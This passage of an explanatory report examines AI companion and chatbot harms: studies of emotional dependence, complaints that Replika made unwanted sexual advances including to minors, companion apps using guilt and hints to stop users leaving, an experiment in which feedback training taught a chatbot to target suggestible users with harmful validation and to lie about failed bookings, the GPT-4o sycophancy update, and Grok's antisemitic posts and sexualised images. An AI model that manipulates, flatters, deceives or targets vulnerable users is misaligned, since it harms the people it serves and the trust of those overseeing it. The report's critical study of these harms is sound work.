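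Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, who described feeling accepted and practising for conversations with people, but also relying on the app too much and withdrawing from others.

### Is "addiction" the right word?

ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, objects to what it calls the "addiction" narrative about chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), it argues that lawmakers are reusing flawed rules written for social media, and that a feature that is "addictive" or harmful for one child may be valuable for another. It opposes laws that limit children's time with chatbots and would rather give parents tools to set the limits.

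Several results support the objection. In a survey four weeks after the Replika trial, 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing, if only for a few days, while 22% of the Replika group had kept using Replika. At the time of the survey, about 40% were still playing and about 9% were still using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week experiment by Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in which people who used a chatbot daily for social and emotional conversation became more attached to it but not more dependent on it. Kirk and colleagues point out that larger doses of an addictive drug usually deepen dependence, whereas their friendliest chatbot created less attachment than a moderately friendly one. Their participants came to no measurable harm, so Kirk and colleagues think displacement, in which chatbot use crowds out healthier activities, may be a better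 description than addiction.

The comparison with word games is a little unfair to those who worry about addiction, because their concern is about a minority of users. Most people who try alcohol don't become alcoholics either, and a trial that gave wine to 78 volunteers for three weeks would probably find few signs of addiction. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on users who showed conflict, withdrawal, tolerance and relapse, along with disrupted schoolwork and sleep, all of which are familiar from gambling. "Addiction" may be a fair description for someone who has tried several times to delete an app and can't, and an average across healthy volunteers is no evidence against it.

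Calling the problem addiction also suggests limiting hours or cutting off access, which could hurt people whose problem is attachment. Nguyen and colleagues describe how users of Soulmate, a companion app, treated its closure as the loss of a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Kirk and colleagues prepared their participants for the end of the study by explaining its purpose and giving them material about relationships with AI. A company that withdraws a companion, as Character.AI did for users under 18, could do something similar.

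If the problem is displacement, limiting hours will help only if people spend the freed time with someone else. None of this excuses companies that encourage compulsive use. ITIF itself objects to a companion that becomes "sad" or distant when a child fails to log in, and some apps press users to stay when they say goodbye.

"Emotional dependence" fits the evidence better than "addiction" as a general term, because it covers distress at losing a chatbot without implying that everyone who feels that distress has a disorder.

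### Lonely, ill and underage users

The participants in these trials were mostly unlike the people in the lawsuits and chat logs. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average age was 40, more than half of the participants were married or in a relationship, and most had never used a companion app. Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults. Both trials, the Replika trial and the Character.AI study had no participants under 18. A teenager with less experience of relationships might become attached faster or tire of the chatbot sooner, and researchers can't tell which from results for adults.

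Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 Replika users who had more mental health problems, more loneliness, lower self-esteem and similar signs of vulnerability with the other 47 users. The more vulnerable group reported no greater effect on their social lives. This is mildly reassuring, but with groups that small, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. It also measured how much people thought the chatbot had affected them, which isn't the same as whether it had harmed them.

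A precise average can also hide serious harm to a few people. About 800 participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues used one of the two friendly versions. If a friendly chatbot had lowered the emotional health of 24 of them (3%) by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is within the trial's margin of error. Among a million users, 3% would be 30,000 people.

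Participants also spent little time talking to the chatbots. Twenty conversations of up to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours, while the 47-year-old man whose case Augustin and colleagues cite talked to a chatbot for more than 300 hours. Volunteers paid to talk to an unfamiliar chatbot may also react differently from someone who sought one out after a bereavement.

Researchers would struggle to justify giving an emotionally intense AI companion to lonely teenagers or psychiatric patients to see whether they become dependent. They could more easily justify studying people who already use one heavily. For example, they could recruit lonely adults who talk to a companion every day, randomly ask half to stop for two months, and compare the groups' loneliness, sleep and time with other people. With parents' consent and a clinician on call, they could run a gentler trial with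 teenagers, asking half to cut down instead of stopping.

Such a trial would need to last well beyond the first few weeks. People who have just given up a companion may feel worse at first because they miss it, even if they are better off without it by the end.

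## Companion apps that make sexual advances or discourage leaving

Companies that run commercial companion apps decide how friendly their chatbots are, as researchers did in the trials of emotional dependence, but the companies earn more when people buy upgrades or keep talking. Users have complained since 2017 that Replika made unwanted sexual advances. Researchers have also found that several apps often respond to a goodbye with messages that guilt-trip the user, express neediness or hint that there is more to say.

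### Eight hundred complaints about Replika

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched reviews of Replika for complaints of sexual harassment, which they defined as unwanted sexual behaviour that makes someone feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. They started with 154,315 English-language reviews written on the US Google Play Store between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. Human readers rejected 240, leaving 800.

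The table shows what the reviewers described. One review can appear in several rows.

| Behaviour | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for the user's photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Advances followed by an offer of a paid upgrade | 93 | 11.6% |
| Advances despite settings or commands meant to prevent them | 85 | 10.6% |
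| Advances very early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Some reviewers wrote that the chatbot continued its advances after they had said no several times or told it they were in a relationship. Replika let users choose a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner, but people who had paid for the sibling or mentor setting still reported advances. In the complaints about upgrades, the chatbot typically flirted or sent a blurred photo, and the app then offered a subscription to continue the conversation or see the picture.

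Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. One, still at elementary school, wrote that the chatbot had flirted and called the two of them a couple. Others complained that it kept sexualising them after they gave their age.

Many reviewers were disgusted or angry, and the minors expressed disgust more often than fear. A few reviewers described panic attacks or sleepless nights. Some were frightened because the chatbot falsely claimed to be watching them through their phone's camera. In 24 reviews, people complained that the advances got in the way of the support they had come for. One long-time user had relied on Replika as a listener when there was nobody else, and found the change painful.

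### What the reviews can show

The 800 reviews make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and 0.5% of all the reviews collected. Neither figure shows how common unwanted advances are among users, because most people never review an app and those with a grievance are probably more likely to. If one in 50 people who received unwanted advances wrote a review that reached the final sample, the 800 reviews would represent 40,000 people; if one in 1,000 did, they would represent 800,000. Nobody knows the real proportion. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* states that 22% of users experienced persistent disregard for their boundaries, but the correct figure is 22% of the 800 reviews.

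The researchers probably missed some complaints, because people checked only the reviews that the model had flagged. There were also no transcripts to check the reviewers' accounts against. Some reviewers were certain that Replika's staff were typing the messages, which shows both that the chatbot could be convincing and that reviewers could be mistaken about what had happened.

The reviews are more useful for seeing when the problem grew. Complaints about harassment rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December 2022, when Luka, the company behind Replika, extended erotic selfies from female avatars to male ones. In one place the paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end two months before that. Publicity is unlikely to explain the peak, which came just before the press covered the story.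 Complaints fell after Luka restricted sexual content in early 2023. This suggests that Luka's choice of features affected how much harassment users experienced.

### Do women receive more unwanted advances?

The reviews don't give the writer's sex, and few reveal an age, so the study can't show whether women received more unwanted advances than men. A commentary in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, asserts that the people affected are typically young women and people of colour, which may be true but can't be confirmed from these reviews.

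Namvarpour and colleagues cite research in which Replika's main users were young men. If so, most recipients of unwanted advances could be men even if women were more likely to receive them. For example, if men made up 70% of users and women were twice as likely to receive unwanted advances, women would be about 46% of recipients.

The predominance of young men could itself put women at higher risk. Luka uses reactions from users, such as "love" and "offensive", to develop its model. If most of the ratings come from young men who enjoy the flirting, the model may learn to flirt with everyone. Afsaneh Razi, who co-wrote the study, also thinks that training on user data without adequate safeguards is the likely cause of the sexual advances. But nobody has shown that this happened at Replika, and a survey of a random sample of its users would answer the question better than more reviews would.

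### The responses of Luka and the Italian regulator

Replika did not respond to a request for comment on the study, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier told the website Jezebel that she had always intended the app to be more of a therapeutic outlet. That intention is hard to reconcile with Luka's advertisements, which in the summer of 2024 promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

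Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's developer, Luka, on 2 February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023) mentions app-store reviews about sexual content, but the authority also found that anyone could open an account with a name, an e-mail address and a gender, and that Replika did not block users who said they were underage. These findings make the minors' reviews more credible, because the app had no safeguard that would have prevented what they described.

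According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Luka told the authority that it didn't offer Replika to minors and was strengthening its age checks. New users would have to enter a date of birth, and anyone whose date showed they were under 18 would have to wait 24 hours before entering another. Luka also limited sexual conversations to people who were already using the app on 1 February 2023. If a user mentioned being under 18 in conversation, the app would ask for a date of birth again, but a child who had lied at sign-up could enter the same false date.

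In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for breaching data protection law, including by having no age checks and an inadequate privacy policy, so the fine is not a ruling that Replika harassed anyone. The Garante's press release on the fine, *AI*, adds that the newer age checks were still deficient and that the authority had opened an inquiry into how Luka trained its model. Luka appealed the fine.

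### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Companion apps can also pressure users emotionally. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors tested how six apps responded when a user tried to leave. They had a GPT model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the companion and then say goodbye. They did this 200 times on each app and sorted the 1,200 replies by hand.

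PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing, never did. The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. A model played the user, so only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract refers to "1,200 real farewells".

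The figure also depends on what counts as manipulation. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a polite host might. Without those, the average for the five apps falls to about 25%. The rest are harder to excuse, such as one companion's reply, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot they had built and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with either an ordinary goodbye or a reply using one of five tactics, chosen at random. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how much they would want to stop using it.

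| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints at something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Role-plays physically holding the user back | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 47.9 |
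| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The paper's claim that they increased engagement "up to 14x" refers to messages sent after the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing". That figure makes the effect sound larger than it was, because people who got an ordinary goodbye sent almost no further messages. The hint extended conversations by about 80 seconds.

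Manipulation may not explain all of that effect. The ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, while the hint gave the user a reason to ask what the chatbot was going to say. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have drawn a few more messages, but the researchers didn't test one.

People don't seem to have stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In a follow-up with 1,160 adults, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. In about three-quarters, people repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite, sometimes reassuring the chatbot as they would a person.

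The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on a close relationship. Guilt had no measurable effect, perhaps because participants had only just met the chatbot. Someone who has confided in a companion every night for a year may find it much harder to ignore a plea to stay. The researchers acknowledge this gap and also recommend studying adolescents.

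The researchers didn't measure trust directly, but participants' ratings suggest that some of these replies could hurt a company. Neediness and role-played restraint made people much more likely to want to quit the app, warn others about it or think the company deserved to be sued. The hint had no significant effect on any of these, even though people rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye. It also kept people longest, so a company that cared only about use and reputation would choose it.

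Recognising the tactic may offer some protection. Curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive manipulative intent, according to the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt*, which summarised the research in 2026.

### Can software harass or manipulate anyone?

Namvarpour and colleagues define AI-induced sexual harassment largely by its effect, as unwanted and inappropriate sexual behaviour by an AI system that creates a hostile environment, violates a user's boundaries or causes distress. They describe human harassers, by contrast, as consciously seeking to intimidate, offend or exert power over someone. If harassment required that intention, Replika probably harassed nobody, because there is no good evidence that its model wanted to humiliate its users. Nearly all 800 reviews describe harassment as the researchers define it, but this is not a separate finding, because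 they selected the reviews using a similar definition.

Defining harassment by its effect makes sense from the user's side, since a sexual message can harm a 12-year-old even if the sender has no intentions. But the same message can distress one person and please another. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that an earlier study by De Freitas found about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with it. Under a test of distress alone, a single mild compliment could count as harassment if it upset an adult who had chosen the romantic setting.

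Britain's Equality Act 2010 offers a way to decide which of these messages count as harassment. Under the Act, unwanted conduct can be harassment because of its purpose or its effect, but a court judging the effect must consider whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect. This test would easily cover Replika's advances to a user who said they were a child and advances that continued after a clear refusal, but it might not cover the mild compliment.

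Requiring intent doesn't automatically clear the company either, because its staff have intentions even if the chatbot has none. By August 2021 Replika was running on a modified version of GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, and reviewers complained about its poor memory. It could easily have ignored a refusal without anyone at Luka wanting it to. But offering a subscription right after a blurred photo looks much more like a business decision. Reviews can't show what Luka's staff intended, though internal documents might, as Meta's rules on romantic talk with children did.

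Manipulation raises the same problem, because the word ordinarily implies that someone is trying to influence people in a way that gets around their judgement. De Freitas and his co-authors leave open whether the clingy replies came from developers' instructions or from training, and whether the apps' designers knew how common they were. A language model could learn to say "leaving already?" from human conversation. On Character.AI, users write many of the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from users. Companies may also train chatbots to keep people talking, and the software could then learn manipulative tactics that nobody asked for.

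If manipulation is defined by its effects, longer conversations aren't enough to show it, since a good joke also keeps people talking. The stronger evidence is that people stayed without enjoying the conversation more, often while repeating that they wanted to leave. By that definition the hint was manipulative, though an 80-second delay is a minor harm. The harm could be greater for someone delayed every night when they should be asleep.

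A regulator that had to prove intent would need a company's internal documents, but one that judged an app by its effect could send it 200 goodbye messages, as these researchers did, and order the company to change the replies. Flourish's results show that such a change is possible. Punishing the company, however, would be fair only if it knew or should have known about the problem. Luka would find it hard to claim ignorance, because users had complained of sexual harassment on Replika's app-store page for more than five years before Italy acted.

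## How training on user approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate suggestible users

Luka uses its customers' reactions to develop Replika, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT also let people rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A company can train its chatbot on these ratings so that it writes more replies of the kind users liked. User ratings are free and arrive constantly. They also come from the people the product is for, whereas paid raters follow a company's guidelines and may want different things than users do.

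People can approve of a reply that is bad for them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. People like to hear that they are right, and they can rate a reply within seconds, while its consequences may take months to appear. They also can't see everything a chatbot does, so they may thank it for a booking it never made. The paper's experiment also gave rise to a more specific worry, that training on user approval could teach a chatbot to pick out the users who reward harmful replies while treating everyone else well.

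### Four settings and thousands of invented users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. They had another model write about 130,000 opening situations. Language models then played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10.

In each round, the researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to respond more as it had in the first group and less as it had in the second. They then collected new conversations with the adjusted chatbot and repeated these steps until the ratings stopped rising.

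| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or drinking | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A good experience after the user tried something risky | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
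| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, and the trained chatbot called the plan clever.

At first, every simulated user rewarded bad replies. This was unrealistic for therapy, where many people value hard truths, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user. Suggestible users rated harmful validation highly, while the others preferred good advice. The chatbot also saw notes on each user, like those a chatbot with long-term memory might keep. Notes on suggestible users might describe them as easily convinced or too reliant on the chatbot, while notes on the others described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were suggestible, the chatbot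 learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The chatbot could learn to target suggestible users without being told who they were. In a follow-up, half the users were suggestible, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for the suggestible ones. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red, and it learned this faster than when the notes described character traits. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical notes and messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with suggestible users and 20% of those with the others.

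### Why targeting raises the average rating

An invented example shows why training can favour this behaviour. Suppose ordinary users rate good advice 0.8 and harmful validation 0.1, while suggestible users rate them 0.2 and 0.9. If 2% of users are suggestible, the average ratings are:

| How the chatbot behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788 |
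| Harmful validation for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Validation for suggestible users, good advice for the rest | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

Targeting gets the highest average, so training favours it. It beats good advice for everyone by only 0.014, which a company could easily overlook. But in each conversation with a suggestible user, validation earns 0.7 more than good advice, and training adjusts the chatbot using individual conversations. If a share s of users is suggestible, the average gain from targeting is

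s × (0.9 − 0.2).

The gain shrinks with the group but stays above zero as long as the group exists and the chatbot can recognise its members.

Suggestible users may be hard to recognise. In this example, validating a suggestible user raises the rating by 0.7, and validating an ordinary user by mistake lowers the rating by the same amount. Validation therefore raises the expected rating only if the person is more likely than not to be suggestible. If the chatbot identifies every suggestible user but also mistakes 3% of ordinary users for suggestible ones, the average rating falls to about 0.781, below the 0.788 for giving everyone good advice.

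Mild flattery can raise a chatbot's ratings even when the cues that a user is suggestible are much weaker. If ordinary users rated a flattering reply 0.7, which is 0.1 below good advice, flattery would earn a higher average rating than good advice whenever the chance that the user was suggestible exceeded one in eight. Training on real ratings may therefore be more likely to produce widespread mild flattery than the well-hidden abuse in the experiment.

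### Tests and remedies that fell short

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed what the chatbots had learned. Even chatbots trained entirely on suggestible users often scored about the same as the original model. When only 2% of users had been suggestible, the remaining differences in scores disappeared. General tests probably don't include the cues that set off the harmful replies.

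The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as for the user's own good, although it often also wrote openly about manipulating the user. Someone reading the reasoning might therefore have noticed some of the manipulation, but could also have found a plausible excuse for it there.

The remedies only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up as much as three-quarters of the data. The examples did improve scores on the standard tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making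 them.

### How far the experiment applies to real users

The experiment shows that training on user approval can teach a chatbot to target suggestible users, but not how often this happens in real products. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings were unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices led to good experiences.

The users' traits were also exaggerated. One user's notes described her as extremely trusting of the chatbot's advice, even when it seemed questionable. The favourite-colour result shows that such an obvious description isn't necessary, but colour still predicted the ratings perfectly, which few real cues would. When the chatbot had to judge from conversation alone, it gave harmful replies to 20% of the users who weren't suggestible. If only 2% of users were suggestible, then with the invented ratings above, those mistakes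 would lower the total rating far more than targeting raised it. The researchers expect the chatbot's error rates would change with the share of suggestible users.

Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024, but the researchers also saw harmful behaviour increase in three of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Today's chatbots are far more capable and may recognise vulnerable people from subtler cues, but they also go through much more safety training. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters more.

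The strongest evidence that real users reward potentially harmful replies comes from ratings of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 user-rated interactions by whether Claude could distort the user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a story of persecution or scripting messages to a partner. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

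Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's scripts or moral judgements, and often regretted it. But approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. A user who doesn't know the belief is false has no reason to rate the chatbot lower for it.

These ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a better reply. The researchers also didn't test whether Claude treated suggestible users differently. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, they found severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300.

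Companies also rarely train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then used the reward model to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies didn't make distorting ones much more or less common, so on these prompts the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for such replies nor corrected for it.

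### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The closest real-world case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on 27 April to limit the problem and began withdrawing the update the next day.

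The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought that changes to the chatbot's memory might also have contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that staff who investigated the update reached much the same conclusion, that training had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

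Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried several versions on small groups of users, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred this one and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it seemed off, but OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

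The episode supports part of what Williams and colleagues found. User ratings probably helped to push a widely used chatbot towards flattery, and the company's tests didn't detect it. But the episode isn't evidence of targeting, because this version flattered people so indiscriminately that they complained almost at once. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. If it had flattered only 2% of users, most people would have had nothing to complain about, and OpenAI might not have noticed for months.

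The withdrawn version was available for less than a week, so it can't explain delusional conversations that lasted for months. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The company kept it to avoid losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems in a model as grounds for delaying its release. Its next major model, GPT-5, was less validating, but some users found it colder. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Experts had told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

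### Later experiments and proposed fixes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to earn more heart reactions, a sign of approval that users gave to only about one message in 1,000. In tests with real users, the version that put most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary one, but its helpfulness score fell by about 16%. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially vulnerable, but hearts don't measure whether the new replies were good for those users.

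The chatbot also learned to get hearts by saying goodbye, since people often give one at the end of a conversation. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a person who was still typing. Manipulative farewells on companion apps keep people talking instead, so what a chatbot learns may depend heavily on which sign of approval a company rewards.

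Meta has since described a more cautious approach for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) judged predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. They relied mainly on trained raters and used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies. The best replies became training examples.

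This reduces the pressure to please users but doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring of several replies also makes sycophancy more common if sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the top scorers. Meta's overall aim was still engagement, and in a week-long test its most successful version raised one measure of engagement by 19.4%. People used the characters more, but this measure doesn't show whether they were better off.

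Shapira and colleagues also propose penalising the chatbot during training for agreeing with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making the chatbot more sycophantic. This addresses the cause directly, but a company would first need a reliable way to recognise false beliefs and agreement with them. The penalty also isn't designed to remove sycophancy the model already had, and it wouldn't cover a lie about a booking, because the user hasn't expressed a false belief.

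Better tests could catch some of what standard tests miss. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. The researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed. To detect whether a model targets suggestible people, they would also need to examine that group separately.

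Personalised chatbots could make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individual users, but concedes that such a model could exploit a person's emotional vulnerabilities and gradually change what they want. In the invented example, low ratings from ordinary users discourage the chatbot from validating everyone. A model trained only on one suggestible person's ratings would lack that restraint. It would receive 0.9 for harmful validation and 0.2 for good advice, and it wouldn't need to identify which users are suggestible.

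A company could check for targeting by sending the chatbot identical messages and changing only the user's history. One history might describe a person who makes their own decisions, and another a person who asks the chatbot's permission for everything. If the chatbot encouraged only the second person to keep gambling, the company would have found targeting that an average satisfaction score would hide. It should take these histories from real conversations, with users' consent, because the cues a chatbot has learned may be hard to guess.

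## Grok: antisemitic posts and sexualised images of women and children

Chatbot replies on the social network X often harm people who are not talking to the chatbot and so cannot rate its replies. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account there, and users can mention it in a conversation to get a public answer. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. More than 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the user was bringing Grok into a conversation under another person's post.

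Grok's public posting also makes abuse easier. Someone who wanted a fake sexual image of a woman he knew once had to find a tool, upload her photo, make the image in private and then publish it elsewhere. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that Grok reduced this to one step, because her photo was often already on X and Grok posted the result there.

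### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok's account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames tended to spread hatred of white people. In one exchange it singled out the surname Steinberg, used by an account that appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in a Texas flood. xAI deleted posts and removed a recent instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

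xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the software around the language model, which it said had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok too responsive to other users' posts, including extremist ones. The faulty instructions told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about offending people. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please. On this account, the cause was a form of sycophancy, except that Jewish readers bore the cost of pleasing the user.

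The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the language model, because a model that reliably refused to praise Hitler would have refused under those instructions too. xAI could test how much the instructions mattered by running the same posts through Grok with and without them. The public evidence is mainly screenshots, so it can't be used to estimate reliably how many of Grok's replies that day were antisemitic.

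In January 2026 the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, published a comparison of six chatbots. It used more than 25,000 exchanges to score how well each chatbot recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. Claude scored highest, with 80 out of 100, and Grok lowest, with 21. A chatbot could lose points just by repeating a hateful claim without challenging it, so Grok's score doesn't mean that 79% of its answers were antisemitic. The ADL also included anti-Zionist claims, and people disagree about which of those are antisemitic. Grok 4 also had the worst score in a test with simulated psychiatric patients.

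There is less evidence about hatred of other minorities. The ADL's test covered extremist material in general, and Bouchaud found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the images Grok had generated. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports biased responses and sexually violent language even in the mode meant for children. None of this shows how often Grok gives, say, anti-Muslim or anti-Black answers, or whether it serves minority users worse than others.

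### Nine days of images

Users had asked Grok to undress women in photos since at least May 2025, but the number of requests rose sharply at the end of December. On 29 December X introduced a feature for altering photos on the platform. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

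Several groups have counted how many of Grok's images were sexualised. Their results differ partly because they counted different things.

| Count | Period | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December to 8 January | People in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% of images |
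| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexualised images of real people without their consent | About 3% of conversations in which Grok made an image |

### How CCDH arrived at three million

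CCDH, the group that tested ChatGPT with three invented 13-year-olds, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Scaling up gives:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

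101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

If the sample was random, sampling error alone gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.97 to 3.03 million for the first total. The interval for children is proportionally wider, from about 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate is based on only 101 images.

Classification errors matter more for the main figure. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), CCDH used an OpenAI model to label the images, and the model had an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines the share of flagged images that were truly sexualised with the share of all sexualised images that the model caught. The same score can fit quite different totals. If those shares were 91% and 99%, the real total would be about 2.8 million. If they were reversed, it would be about 3.3 million.

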